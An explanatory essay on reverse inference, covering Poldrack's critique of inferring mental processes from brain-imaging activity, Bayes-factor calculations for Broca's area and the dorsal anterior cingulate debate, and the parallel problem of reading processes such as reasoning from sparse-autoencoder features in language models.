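# Reverse inference: reading cognitive processes from activity inside brains and language models

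## What is being inferred when a mental process is read from internal activity?

Reverse inference is reasoning from activity inside a system to the cognitive process the system is carrying out. Neuroscientists use it when they see a brain region respond during a task and conclude that the volunteer felt fear or recalled a memory. Forward inference goes from a known process or task to the activity it produces, as when an experimenter frightens a volunteer and observes which brain regions respond. Researchers who study AI language models now use reverse inference when they see a component of a model become active and conclude that the model is reasoning or deceiving someone.

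The standard analysis of reverse inference is the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack's *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006). He found an "epidemic" of it in the discussion sections of brain-imaging papers, including his own. In *What Can Neuroimaging Tell Us About the Mind?* (2004), he and Anthony Wagner had recommended the method, treating activity in well-studied brain structures as a marker for particular processes.

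### Punishing cheats and suckling pups

*The Neural Basis of Altruistic Punishment* (2004), by de Quervain, Fischbacher and colleagues, is a study of revenge that Poldrack picked out. Volunteers played a money game in pairs. Player A could entrust 10 money units to player B, who already had 10. The experimenter quadrupled A's units, so B then held 50 and could send half back or keep everything. When B kept everything, A had one minute to decide on a punishment, while the team scanned A's brain with positron emission tomography (PET), which here tracked blood flow with a radioactive tracer. In one condition, each punishment point took two units from B and cost A nothing. In another, the points were symbolic and B lost nothing. The caudate nucleus, part of a deep brain structure called the striatum, was more active when the punishment was real. Earlier studies had found the caudate active when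 people won money or took cocaine or nicotine, so de Quervain and colleagues concluded that people get satisfaction from punishing those who break norms.

The other study put mother rats in a scanner. Its lead author, Craig Ferris, describes the set-up in *Applications in Awake Animal Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2022). Pups four to eight days old lay in a cradle beneath the mother, and during the scan the team pulled away a thin plastic sheet so that the pups could feed. Suckling raised the signal in the mother's dopamine circuitry, which neuroscientists associate with reward. Cocaine raised the signal in virgin females but mostly lowered it in mothers. The team concluded from the difference in the striatum that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine", a phrase that Poldrack quotes. A press release from the Society for Neuroscience, *Maternal Nursing Instinct Found to Be More Biologically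 Rewarding Than Ingesting Cocaine* (2004), went further and began "Given the choice, female rats prefer" nursing, although the rats in the scanner were not given a choice.

Other researchers did give rats the choice, and the results only partly fit the scans. Katharine Seip, in *Behavioral and neuroanatomical substrates contributing to motivation in the postpartum female rat*, paired one chamber with pups and another with cocaine and recorded where the mothers went. Many mothers chose the pup chamber soon after giving birth, though most preferred cocaine later. But when the alternative to cocaine was a saline injection, mothers preferred the drug more strongly than virgins did. If activity in the dopamine circuitry measured reward, we would expect the opposite from the scans. Pereira and Morrell (2020), in *Infralimbic Cortex Biases Preference Decision Making for Offspring over Competing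 Cocaine-Associated Stimuli*, chose a low dose of cocaine so that mothers would divide fairly evenly between pups and drug, which suggests that their preference depends on the dose.

### The form of the argument

Both studies fit a pattern that Poldrack sets out in three steps:

1. In this study, brain area Z was active during task A.
2. In other studies, area Z was active when cognitive process X was supposedly under way.
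3. Therefore process X was under way during task A.

In the punishment study, Z is the caudate, A is real versus symbolic punishment, and X is reward. The argument is deductively invalid because it commits the error called affirming the consequent. "If X, then Z" and "Z" do not together imply "X", since something other than X may have produced Z. The argument would be valid if area Z were active only when process X was under way, but brain regions are rarely that selective. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* (2025) cites the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf's observation that some regions take part in a "wildly heterogeneous-seeming array of activities".

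Reverse inference is deductively invalid but can still provide evidence, just as clouds are a reason to take an umbrella. Its strength depends on how much more often the brain area is active with the mental process than without it, and on how likely the process was beforehand. Poldrack combines these two quantities using Bayes' theorem. He also defends reverse inference as a way to generate hypotheses. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called this abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to a possible explanation that must then be tested separately.

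The second step deserves as much suspicion as the third. The researchers in the other studies didn't observe process X directly either. They set a task, such as winning money, and assumed that it engaged reward. Poldrack points out that inferring mental processes from behaviour raises the same problem. A psychologist who takes a slow answer as a sign of emotional conflict is also reasoning backwards, and slow answers have many causes.

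De Quervain and colleagues had more evidence than the three steps. They predicted the caudate response, which puts them in a better position than someone who explains an unexpected result after the fact. They also looked at the 11 men who punished as hard as they could when punishment was free. Among these men, those with a stronger caudate response in that condition also tended to spend more on punishing when it cost them money. This supports the idea that the caudate response reflects expected satisfaction. It would also fit a caudate that tracks how determined a man is to act, whether or not acting pleases him, and de Quervain and colleagues describe the dorsal striatum as a key area for goal-directed behaviour.

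### What it means for a brain region to be active

The first step looks like a plain observation, but "area Z was active" is shorthand for a comparison. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the method of the rat study and of most work in this field, picks up changes in the oxygen content of blood, which follow changes in nerve-cell activity after a delay of seconds. The image consists of small blocks called voxels. For each voxel, software tests whether the signal was stronger in one condition than in another, and the voxels that pass a statistical threshold form the coloured patches in published pictures. Those patches are the activations. Authors report the peak of each patch as three coordinates in a standard brain. PET studies use the same convention, and de Quervain and colleagues placed their caudate response at (6, 22, 4): 6 millimetres to the right of a fixed origin, 22 in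 front of it and 4 above. A voxel outside the patches may have been active too. Henson (2006), in *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*, warns that missing the threshold is not evidence of inactivity. (He uses "forward inference" in a sense of his own, for deciding between theories by means of different patterns of brain activity.)

The result therefore depends on what the experimenters subtract. In the punishment study, the same men made the same sort of decision throughout, but different subtractions picked out different brain regions. Subtracting symbolic punishment from real punishment left the caudate and the thalamus, a nearby relay structure. When the team then subtracted rounds in which a random device, not player B, had determined that B kept the money, the caudate remained but the thalamus did not. Subtracting free punishment from costly punishment instead left two regions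 at the front of the brain, in areas that the paper links to weighing one consideration against another.

When surgeons use fMRI to find a patient's language areas before an operation, the result depends on what the language task is compared with. Voets, Ashtari and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus recommendations for clinical functional MRI applied to language mapping*, warn that a listening task is a poor guide to which hemisphere handles language unless the analysis accounts for the processing of sound, which engages both. *A New Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Localizer for Preoperative Language Mapping* (2022) explains that rest is a bad control condition because it involves no seeing, hearing or moving to subtract from the task, and because nobody can monitor what a patient is thinking about while looking at a cross on a screen. A well-chosen control narrows down what the task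 added, but it cannot establish that the region responds to nothing else. *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* (2022) attributes this limit to standard analyses in general.

### What researchers record inside a language model

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Successive layers revise these lists, and the model uses the final result to predict the next token. The intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Unlike an activation in brain imaging, an activation in a model is the value of a unit on a particular input and does not depend on a comparison condition.

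A single number in the list, or neuron, seldom has a tidy meaning. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, describe two obstacles: networks spread one concept over many neurons, and one neuron can respond to several concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions, meaning fixed patterns across many neurons at once, and call each such direction a feature. Their usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that they train on recorded activations. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each list of activations, x, as a weighted sum:

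x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction from the dictionary, and each f is the strength of that direction on the token. Training pushes the sum to match x closely while keeping most of the strengths at zero, so only a few of the dictionary's many thousands of entries are used to describe any one token. A feature "fires" when its f is above zero.

A circuit is a set of connected units that together carry out part of a computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a circuit that Wang and colleagues traced in 2023. Its units are attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and together they identify the indirect object of a sentence. After "Mary and John went to the shop and John gave a drink to", the circuit makes the model more likely to continue with "Mary". Researchers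 can also build circuits from sparse autoencoder features.

The features in the dictionary come without labels. To label one, a researcher or another language model collects the passages on which it fires most strongly, looks for what they have in common and writes a short description. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) mentions a well-known example, a "Golden Gate Bridge feature". That label names a topic in the text. The passages alone cannot justify a label such as "reasoning", which names something the model is supposedly doing. This method also leaves out other kinds of text on which the feature fires more weakly.

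Take an invented case. Feature 4,112 in some model fires most strongly on worked proofs and on passages full of "therefore" and "it follows that", and someone labels it "reasoning". Later the model solves a logic puzzle and the feature fires. The inference goes:

1. While the model was solving the puzzle, feature 4,112 was active.
2. In the passages behind the label, feature 4,112 was active where the text contained reasoning.
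3. Therefore the model was reasoning about the puzzle.

This is Poldrack's argument with a feature in place of a brain area, and it is open to the same objection. The feature might respond to the word "therefore" or to the formal tone of textbooks. An experimenter can check for this by inserting such words into unrelated text. The argument also has a weakness that the brain version lacks, because its second premise concerns what the text contained, whereas both premises in the punishment study concern what happened in people. A model can process a written argument without reasoning, much as a typist can copy out a proof without following it.

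### Four claims that one observation can seem to support

"The reasoning feature fired" may lead a reader to any of four conclusions, and they call for different evidence.

The most modest inference is that the model *represents a concept*, meaning that an observer could recover information about a concept such as logical implication from the model's activity. This is often true but often matters little. Hu and colleagues cite findings that language models encode linguistic properties that their task does not require. They report something similar for human vision, where researchers can read the category of a seen object from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

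Saying that *a process is taking place* means that the system is doing something on this occasion. A model that summarises a novel about a swindler has to represent deception, but it doesn't deceive anyone. In both of Poldrack's examples, researchers claimed that a process was taking place, namely reward in the player and in the rat.

Even then, the process may not affect the output. A model might work through a puzzle and still print an answer it had memorised from a similar one. To show that *the process contributes to the output*, an experimenter has to intervene by removing or increasing the activity and seeing what changes. Seip did this with rats. When she temporarily inactivated the ventral tegmental area, a major source of dopamine, mothers lost their preference for the pup chamber, while virgin females kept theirs for the cocaine chamber. Ferris's scans had shown that suckling and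 cocaine both excited dopamine circuitry, but the two preferences did not depend on this area in the same way. Hu and colleagues caution that an intervention that changes behaviour shows that a component matters, but several accounts of what the component does may fit the same change.

*A general capability* is an ability that holds up across a range of conditions. Saying that a model can reason implies that it can handle new puzzles, reworded ones and unfamiliar subject matter, and one feature firing on one puzzle is little evidence of that. The press release about the rats made a similarly large leap, from signals in a scanner to what female rats prefer. The absence of activity doesn't rule out a capability either, because a system can have a capability it isn't using, as a sleeping chess player does.

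### Where brains and models differ

Evidence is much easier to gather from models than from brains. A voxel in a brain scan combines the activity of a great many nerve cells, measured indirectly through changes in the blood that lag by seconds. A researcher with full access to a model can read every number exactly, run the same input a thousand times, and alter one unit while leaving the rest alone. The methods are often similar. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that training a simple classifier on a model's activations is essentially the same technique as multi-voxel pattern analysis, which neuroscientists already used on brain scans.

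Human brains share an anatomy. Everyone has a caudate nucleus in roughly the same place, and once software has fitted individual brains to a standard one, researchers can compare a response at (6, 22, 4) with responses at the same coordinates in other laboratories' studies. The second step of Poldrack's argument relies on this shared anatomy, because it appeals to what the *same* area did in other studies. Language models have no agreed anatomy. Feature 4,112 belongs to the dictionary that one sparse autoencoder learned from one model, and Hu and colleagues stress that such a dictionary is not the only way to divide up the model's activity. When researchers train several autoencoders independently, individual features may fail to reappear, although the broader subspaces they occupy do recur. A newly found "reasoning" feature therefore has no earlier studies to support it, only the passages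 used to name it, and anyone who wants better support for the second step has to run experiments on that feature.

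## How much can activity in one brain region tell us?

Poldrack uses clouds and rain to show how to calculate the strength of evidence. If it rains on 20 days in every 100, clouds appear on 30, and rain never falls from a clear sky, then 20 of the 30 cloudy days are rainy. Seeing clouds therefore raises the probability of rain from 0.20 to 0.67. The same calculation can show how strongly activity in a brain region indicates a mental process, provided that someone has counted how often the region is active with the process and without it.

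### Bayes' theorem for a process and an activation

Write X for "the process is taking place" and Z for "the region is active". A vertical bar means "given that", so P(Z | X) is the probability that the region is active given that the process is taking place. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of the process once a researcher has observed the activity:

P(X | Z) = P(Z | X) P(X) / [ P(Z | X) P(X) + P(Z | not X) P(not X) ]

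P(X) is the prior, the probability of the process before anyone looks at the scan, and P(X | Z) is the posterior, its probability afterwards. P(Z | X) is the region's sensitivity to the process, and P(Z | not X) is the false-positive rate, the probability that the region is active when the process is not taking place. The numerator is the probability that the process and the activity occur together, and the denominator adds the probability that the activity occurs without the process.

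The theorem is easier to use with odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 0.5 is odds of 1 and a probability of 0.8 is odds of 4. In this form the theorem is a single multiplication:

P(X | Z) / P(not X | Z) = [ P(Z | X) / P(Z | not X) ] × [ P(X) / P(not X) ]

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

The Bayes factor here is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, which is the region's selectivity for the process. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, stress that the multiplier is the same whatever the prior. In the weather example, clouds appear on all of the rainy days and on 10 of the 80 dry ones, which makes the Bayes factor 1/0.125, or 8. It turns odds of 1 to 4 into odds of 2 to 1. (Poldrack divides sensitivity by how often the region is active across all tasks, including those that engage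 the process. That ratio changes with the mix of tasks, and the Bayes factor avoids this.)

High sensitivity alone doesn't make brain activity good evidence of a cognitive process. *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience* (Calzavarini and Cevolani, 2022) quotes an example from Tal Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, an automated database of published brain scans. Suppose that difficult working-memory tasks, in which people hold information in mind for a short time, activate the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex 80% of the time. Activity there wouldn't imply an 80% chance of working memory, because pain and the recognition of emotions might activate the region just as often. The Bayes factor would then be 0.8/0.8, or 1, so the activity would be no evidence of working memory over those alternatives.

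### Broca's area and language

Poldrack tried the calculation on the familiar inference that activity in Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe, means a person is processing language. He used BrainMap, a database of published imaging results that held 3,222 comparisons between conditions from 749 papers in September 2005. He drew a cube 20 millimetres wide around a point 37 millimetres to the left of the standard origin, 18 in front of it and 18 above it. An earlier study had found that point active when people processed either the sounds or the meanings of words. He counted the comparisons with an activation inside the cube.

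| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |

The rest is division:

- Sensitivity: 166/869 = 0.191
- False-positive rate: 199/2,353 = 0.0846, or about 0.085
- Bayes factor: 0.191/0.0846 = 2.26, or about 2.3

If someone thought language was as likely as not to be involved before seeing the scan, their prior odds were 1 and their posterior odds are 2.26. They should now be 69% confident that it was involved (2.26/3.26 = 0.69).

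Poldrack uses a convention from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, in which a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, one between 3 and 10 is moderate, and one above 10 is strong, so a factor of 2.3 is weak. The cut-offs are arbitrary, much like the 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and a stricter scale in common use sets the cut-off for strong evidence at 20.

We learn even less when the region is inactive. It showed no activation in 81% of the language comparisons and 92% of the others, so the Bayes factor for inactivity is 0.88, which lowers a prior probability of 0.5 only to 0.47.

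These figures depend on which comparisons BrainMap's staff filed under "language", and that label is only a stand-in for language processing. For example, a volunteer may silently name the pictures in a task filed under memory. Such cases add to the false-positive rate and make the region look less selective than it is. Poldrack considers the database's coarse categories the main limitation of his analysis.

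### What the prior does

Poldrack chose the even prior as an illustration. In the database, 869 of the 3,222 comparisons, or 27%, concerned language. That prior is equivalent to odds of 0.37, which the Bayes factor raises to 0.83, for a posterior of 0.45. The same result can be read directly from the table: 166 of the 365 comparisons that activated the cube were language comparisons, so guessing "language" from an activation there would have been wrong more often than right.

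With a prior of 0.10, the activation raises the odds of language from 1/9 to 0.25, which gives a posterior of 0.20. The probability of language has doubled, but the odds are still four to one against it. Reaching a posterior of 0.90 from the same prior would take a Bayes factor of 81. With the sensitivity unchanged, the region would have to be active in at most five of the 2,353 other comparisons, rather than the 199 in which it was active.

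The Bayes factor also limits how much an activation can raise the probability that a cognitive process is engaged. For a Bayes factor of k, the largest possible rise is (√k − 1)/(√k + 1). For Broca's area, this is about 20 percentage points, reached when the prior is close to 0.40.

The right prior depends on the task. Poldrack notes that it should be written P(X | task), and *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* (Cao and Reimann, 2020) repeats the point for studies of shoppers. A volunteer who is reading sentences is almost certainly processing language. If we put the prior at 0.95, an activation in Broca's area raises it only to 0.98, so the scan adds little. If the volunteer is judging the brightness of grey squares, the prior is low and stays fairly low after an activation. The 27% from the BrainMap database doesn't help with either task, because it reflects what researchers chose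 to study and what BrainMap's staff had entered by 2005.

Researchers mostly use reverse inference when the process they infer has a low prior probability. If an experimenter manipulates a process directly, there is little doubt that it is present. Reverse inference becomes attractive when the task was designed for something else and unexpected activity needs explaining. Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, writes that people almost always use it in areas "where one doesn't know what to expect". In these cases, the process remains improbable even after researchers see activity in a region that is modestly selective for it.

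Poldrack's lecture slides, *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, quote a claim that people with an unfavourable view of the American politician John Edwards felt disgust at pictures of him. The claim is based on activity in the insula, a fold of cortex that it associates with negative emotions. The prior probability of disgust might not be low here, since people who dislike a politician may well feel some disgust when they see him. But most of the confidence would then come from knowing that they disliked him, and the scan would add to it only to the extent that the insula responds selectively to disgust.

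Medical researchers face the same problem when they infer a disorder from brain anatomy. *Building diagnostic neuroimaging biomarkers for psychiatric disorders using reverse inference approaches* (Liloia, Costa and colleagues, 2024) describes software that uses Bayes factors to find where anatomical changes are selective for one disorder. For autism, it picked out regions where the posterior probability was at least 0.9. A Bayes factor of 9 is enough to reach that threshold if the prior is 0.5, but in a clinic where one patient in 20 is autistic, the same factor would give a posterior of only 0.32.

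### Why smaller regions did better

Poldrack repeated the BrainMap search with cubes of other widths around the same point. The Bayes factors below are his, and the posteriors are calculated from them.

| Width of cube | Bayes factor | Posterior from 0.50 | Posterior from 0.27 | Posterior from 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| 12 mm | 2.4 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| 20 mm | 2.3 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
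| 40 mm | 1.7 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.16 |

Only the smallest cube provides more than weak evidence. Researchers who write "Broca's area" usually mean a much larger region, often a fold of the left frontal lobe that, in one standard atlas, has the volume of a cube about 28 millimetres wide. If the trend in the table holds, activation somewhere in that fold roughly doubles the odds that language processing is involved.

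Later experiments suggest why the size of the region matters. In *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012) had volunteers read sentences and lists of made-up words, with a memory test after each. The team picked out voxels that responded more to the sentences, as candidates for language processing, and voxels that responded more to the made-up words, which are harder to remember, as candidates for a general role in demanding tasks. They then tested both sets in six more experiments, on arithmetic, working memory and several kinds of mental control. The two kinds of voxel were next to each other within Broca's area, so a large cube will include some of both.

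The language areas also vary in position from person to person. *The Extended Language Network* (2026), a study of 772 people, points out that in any one person, a block of voxels fixed in a standard brain will always include some tissue that does not respond to language. It may also include neighbouring tissue that responds to hard tasks of any kind. Poldrack's cubes were fixed blocks of this sort, so part of the weakness he measured probably comes from the cubes rather than the language tissue inside them. Researchers can avoid this problem by locating the language areas in each volunteer separately, for example by comparing responses to sentences with responses to made-up words.

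The 4-millimetre cube has less than a hundredth of the volume of the 20-millimetre one, so fewer of the published activations fall inside it. Its Bayes factor of 4.5 therefore rests on fewer cases and is less certain. Its sensitivity is also lower, so this stronger evidence is available less often.

### Raising the selectivity or the prior

The odds form of the theorem gives two ways to strengthen a reverse inference, and Poldrack discusses both. One is to base the inference on a more selective region or network. Experimenters can't change how selective a region is, but they can estimate its selectivity, and they can use a smaller region. Poldrack also suggests that a network of regions may be more selective than any one of them.

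Researchers can also raise the prior, for instance by choosing a task that is very likely to engage the process. This makes the conclusion more likely to be correct, but it doesn't make the activation more informative. With a prior of 0.90, an activation in Broca's area gives a posterior of 0.95, an increase of only 0.05.

Behaviour can also raise the prior. In Poldrack's example, Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people as they considered "personal" moral dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save several others, and "impersonal" ones. Greene's team inferred from differences in three brain regions that the two kinds of dilemma engaged emotion to different degrees. They also found that people took longer to call the act appropriate than inappropriate in personal dilemmas, while the pattern was reversed in impersonal ones. The team took the delay as a sign that people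 who approved of a personal act had to overcome an emotional reaction.

But slow answers have other causes, so their weight as evidence also depends on a Bayes factor. Suppose slow answers multiplied the odds of emotional conflict by 2.26, as activity in Broca's area does for language, and the brain activity multiplied them by the same amount again. Together they would multiply the odds by 5.1 and raise a prior probability of 0.10 to 0.36. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes the two measurements are independent once we know whether emotional conflict occurred. A person who spends longer on a dilemma may show more brain activity for that reason alone, in which case the second measurement partly repeats the first.

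### The "reverse inference fallacy"

*When fixing problems kills personal development* (2023), a brain-imaging study of how people think about their real and ideal selves, reports that Poldrack's critique led some researchers to believe that all reverse inferences are invalid, and calls this conclusion unwarranted. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* (2025), a primer on measuring blood oxygen in the brain with light, still teaches a strict version of the critique, saying that researchers cannot infer a person's cognitive state from activation alone. It gives the example of the amygdala, which responds to fearful faces but also to surprise, learning and attention. The primer is right that activation alone cannot establish a cognitive state, but it may still be evidence of one. In this example, that depends on how much more often the amygdala is active with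 fear than without it.

Poldrack himself rejects the phrase "reverse inference fallacy". By 2013 it had become common in peer reviews, and he suspected that authors blamed him for it. "I would never use this phrase in a review," he wrote, adding that he had never painted the method as "wholly fallacious". He had called it a fallacy under deductive logic, and had then measured how much it was worth as evidence. He wrote the post in response to a paper by Florian Hutzler, who argued that reverse inference can be sound when the earlier evidence comes from the same task. Poldrack accepted the analysis but objected that researchers rarely have such evidence when they use reverse inference to explain an activation.

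## Can databases of published brain scans measure selectivity?

Neuroscientists estimate selectivity using counts from databases of published results. Staff enter the results by hand in BrainMap, the database that Poldrack used for Broca's area, while a program collects them for Neurosynth.

### From a paper to a count

BrainMap's staff read each paper, copy out the coordinates of its activations and file every comparison between conditions under a category such as language or memory. This lets the database separate a paper's language task from its other tasks, but the work is slow. About a decade after Poldrack's search, according to *The global landscape of cognition*, BrainMap had grown from 749 papers to only 2,390, with 11,353 comparisons and 91,039 coordinates. *Neurosynth Compose* (Kent, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of studies linking brain anatomy to mental states at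 more than 60,000.

Neurosynth covers far more papers and reads them far less carefully. Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues (2011), in *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data*, describe the procedure:

1. The program scans the tables of an online article for rows that look like brain coordinates. It discards impossible values and ignores any coordinates in the running text or the supplements.
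2. It counts the words in the article. A study counts as a "pain" study if the word "pain" makes up at least one word in every 1,000.
3. It divides the brain into 231,202 voxels, each 2 millimetres wide. For each study, it marks a voxel as active if the study reported a coordinate within 10 millimetres of it, and as inactive otherwise.
4. For each voxel and each term, it sorts the studies into four groups, according to whether the voxel was active and whether the term was present.

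The result is a table like the one for Broca's area, but for every voxel and every term. The program doesn't separate the comparisons within a paper. If a team scanned people during painful heat and also during a memory test, and the paper uses the word "pain" often enough, all of the paper's coordinates count towards "pain". The program also treats a fall in activity like a rise, although Yarkoni and colleagues found that authors report few falls.

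The program uses these tables to draw two brain maps for each term. The forward map gives the probability that a study using the term reports activity at a given voxel. The reverse map gives the probability that a study reporting activity at that voxel uses the term. The two maps can look very different. For working memory, the forward map highlighted the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, among other regions, while the reverse map highlighted areas nearer the front of the brain and in the parietal lobe. Some frontal regions were often active in studies of pain and emotion but even more often in other studies, so activity there made it less likely that a study was about pain or emotion.

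### Why the reverse maps use a prior of 0.5

A reverse map needs a prior for each term. Yarkoni and his colleagues gave every term a prior of 0.5 instead of the more obvious choice, the share of studies that use the term, because these shares vary widely. In *Still not selective*, a 2015 blog post, Yarkoni puts "memory" at about 16% of the studies in Neurosynth, which by then took its terms from abstracts, and "pain" at about 3.5%. If these shares were the priors, common terms would have higher posteriors than rare ones across most of the brain, whatever the scans showed.

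With an even prior, the posterior odds equal the Bayes factor, so anyone can recover the Bayes factor from a value p on the map:

Bayes factor = p / (1 − p)

A value of 0.9 corresponds to a Bayes factor of 9. The program also adds two imaginary studies to its counts, one with activity and one without, so that rare terms don't produce extreme values. The reverse maps are useful for comparing terms, but a value of 0.9 for "pain" does not mean that nine in ten studies with activity at that voxel are about pain.

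The program also tests whether a term is associated with activity at a voxel and reports the result as a z-score. A high z-score means that the observed association would be very unlikely if the two were unrelated, but it does not measure the size of the association.

### How well the automatic method works

Yarkoni and colleagues checked the program against a database of coordinates that people had entered by hand. The program found 84% of the true coordinates, with a specificity of 97%. They also read 265 studies that the program had selected for pain, and found 66 with a valid comparison of painful stimulation with a baseline. A conventional analysis of those 66 gave a map that correlated at 0.84 with the program's map. So the errors largely averaged out for a broad topic like pain, even though most of the 265 papers lacked a valid comparison.

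The team then tested whether a classifier trained on Neurosynth could identify what individual people had been doing in the scanner. The classifier assigned each of 281 scans, taken from studies of working memory, emotional pictures and painful heat, to one of those three categories. It correctly labelled 94% of the working-memory scans, 70% of the emotion scans and 65% of the pain scans, where guessing would get 33%. It wrongly labelled only 2% of the other scans as pain, so the label "pain" had a Bayes factor of about 32, but only against working memory and emotional pictures. When the classifier chose between pairs of terms from a set of 25, its average accuracy was 72%, against 50% for guessing, and it could not distinguish "executive" from "working memory" at all.

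These checks show that the program copies coordinates well and can distinguish broad topics, but not that it can establish what a single region does. Two psychologists used it for that purpose in 2015, by which time Neurosynth had more than tripled in size. Version 0.6, which *Gene Expression Correlates of the Cortical Network Underlying Sentence Processing* used, contains 413,429 activation peaks from 11,406 studies.

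### Is the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex selective for pain?

The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC) lies on the inner surface of each hemisphere, above the fibres that connect the two halves of the brain. Researchers have linked it to pain, executive control (keeping behaviour in line with a goal), conflict between competing responses, and salience (how much something stands out as important). In *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015) argued that dACC activity is good evidence for pain, although activity in a region linked to so many processes seems to be poor evidence for any one of them.

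They looked up 21 terms from these four groups in Neurosynth. Every term was associated with some activity in the dACC on the forward maps, but only "pain", "painful" and "noxious" covered much of it on the reverse maps. They then chose eight evenly spaced points along the midline of the dACC and compared "pain" (410 studies), "executive" (531), "conflict" (246) and "salience" (222). "Pain" passed their threshold, a z-score of 3.1, at seven of the eight points, "conflict" at one, and the other two terms at none. The highest z-score for "pain" was 11.98, close to the 13.30 for "visual" in the visual cortex. When they searched all of Neurosynth's psychological terms, "pain" had the highest z-score at six of the eight points.

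Yarkoni (2015), whose database this was, rejected the conclusion in a blog post, *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain*. He objected first that Lieberman and Eisenberger had compared pain with only three groups of rivals, although the database had more than 3,000 terms. He likened this to offering people four colours and concluding that they like only the most popular one. Other researchers had linked the dACC to fear, to learning what things are worth and to autonomic control, the regulation of functions such as heart rate. The reverse maps for such terms also showed associations in parts of the dACC.

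He also objected to ranking terms by z-score, because z-scores measure the strength of the evidence for an association, not the strength of the association. Suppose a region is active in 20% of the studies that use a term and in 5% of the rest, a Bayes factor of 4. In a database of 10,900 studies, a term that appears in 400 of them would have a z-score of about 13 and a term that appears in 100 would have a z-score of about 7, although activity in the region is equally good evidence for both.

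When Yarkoni ranked terms by their values on the reverse maps instead, the order changed. At (0, 22, 26), "experiencing" came first with 86%, followed by "pain" with 82% and "empathic" with 81%. At (4, 10, 28), "aversive" and "anxiety disorders" came first with 79%, and "pain" ranked lower.

Lieberman and Eisenberger used z-scores because a rare term can reach a high value on the map by chance when only a few studies use it. Some of the terms that outranked pain may be such cases. Yarkoni agreed that this happens but thought the remedy was to wait for more data. The number of studies also can't explain why "pain" scored higher than "executive", since more studies use "executive". The objection to z-scores therefore applies more strongly to the search through all of the terms than to that comparison.

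Yarkoni also compared pairs of terms directly, using only studies that mentioned one term but not the other. Studies of pain activated the dACC more often than studies of emotion or touch did. He found no clear difference when he compared pain with salience, fear or autonomic control. But each comparison used only a few hundred studies, as he pointed out, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

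### The reply, and what "selective" means

Lieberman and Eisenberger answered on Lieberman's blog, and Yarkoni quoted their answer at length in his second post. They said they meant that pain activates the dACC more reliably than executive control, conflict and salience do, not that only pain activates it. They would have been just as happy with "preferentially activated" in the title. They also pointed out that Yarkoni and his colleagues had written "selectively associated" in 2011 after comparing three terms.

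They chose those three rivals because other researchers had long explained away the dACC's response to pain as a by-product of some more general cognitive function. They grouped fear and autonomic control with pain as distress-related processes. Many experiments on fear also use electric shocks, so some of the activity in "fear" studies may be a response to pain.

The point about shocks is reasonable, but Yarkoni replied that it applies equally in reverse, since pain frightens people and some of the activity in "pain" studies may therefore be a response to fear. He also argued that if researchers can choose which rival functions to compare, one team could show that the dACC is selective for fear and another that it is selective for reward, and both would be right by the same definition. He proposed that a region should count as selective for a function only if it has a negligible association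 with the other readily available candidate functions, including the main ones in the literature, a standard the dACC does not meet.

The two sides disagreed less about the data than about what "selective" means. Yarkoni accepted that painful stimulation preferentially activates parts of the dACC, especially towards the back. He also thought that parts of the region probably matter more for some aspect of pain than for many other proposed functions, such as monitoring conflict.

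In *Pain in the ACC?*, a 2016 letter, Wager, Atlas and colleagues, including Yarkoni and Poldrack, tested the claim in a different way. Neurosynth contained 647 studies with activity within 8 millimetres of (0, 10, 34), one of the seven points that Lieberman and Eisenberger had found selective for pain. Members of Wager's laboratory read the titles and abstracts of the first 240 and noted what each study was about. Pain was the topic of 12%, or about 29 studies, while half were about cognition and 20% about social or emotional processes. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* reports that other topics included attention (19%), memory and emotion (12% each), and language (8%). Wager and colleagues concluded that the dACC is not especially selective for pain.

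### How 82% and 12% can both be right

The figure of 82% for pain at (0, 22, 26) assumes an even prior, so it corresponds to a Bayes factor of 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6. That is moderate evidence on the scale that Poldrack used, and almost the same as he found for the smallest cube in Broca's area. Now suppose that only 3% of studies are about pain:

- Prior odds: 0.03/0.97 = 0.031
- Posterior odds: 4.6 × 0.031 = 0.14
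- Posterior probability: 0.14/1.14 = 0.12

The probability of pain rises from 3%, a figure chosen for illustration, to about 12%. With Yarkoni's figure of 3.5%, it rises to 14%. Even when a region is more than four times as likely to be active in a study of pain as in other studies, most of the studies that find it active can still be about something else.

Lieberman and Eisenberger warn that a map value of 0.82 does not mean an 82% chance that an activation came from a study with the map's term.

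The close match with the 12% that Wager and colleagues found is partly luck, because the two published figures are for points about 14 millimetres apart and come from different kinds of count.

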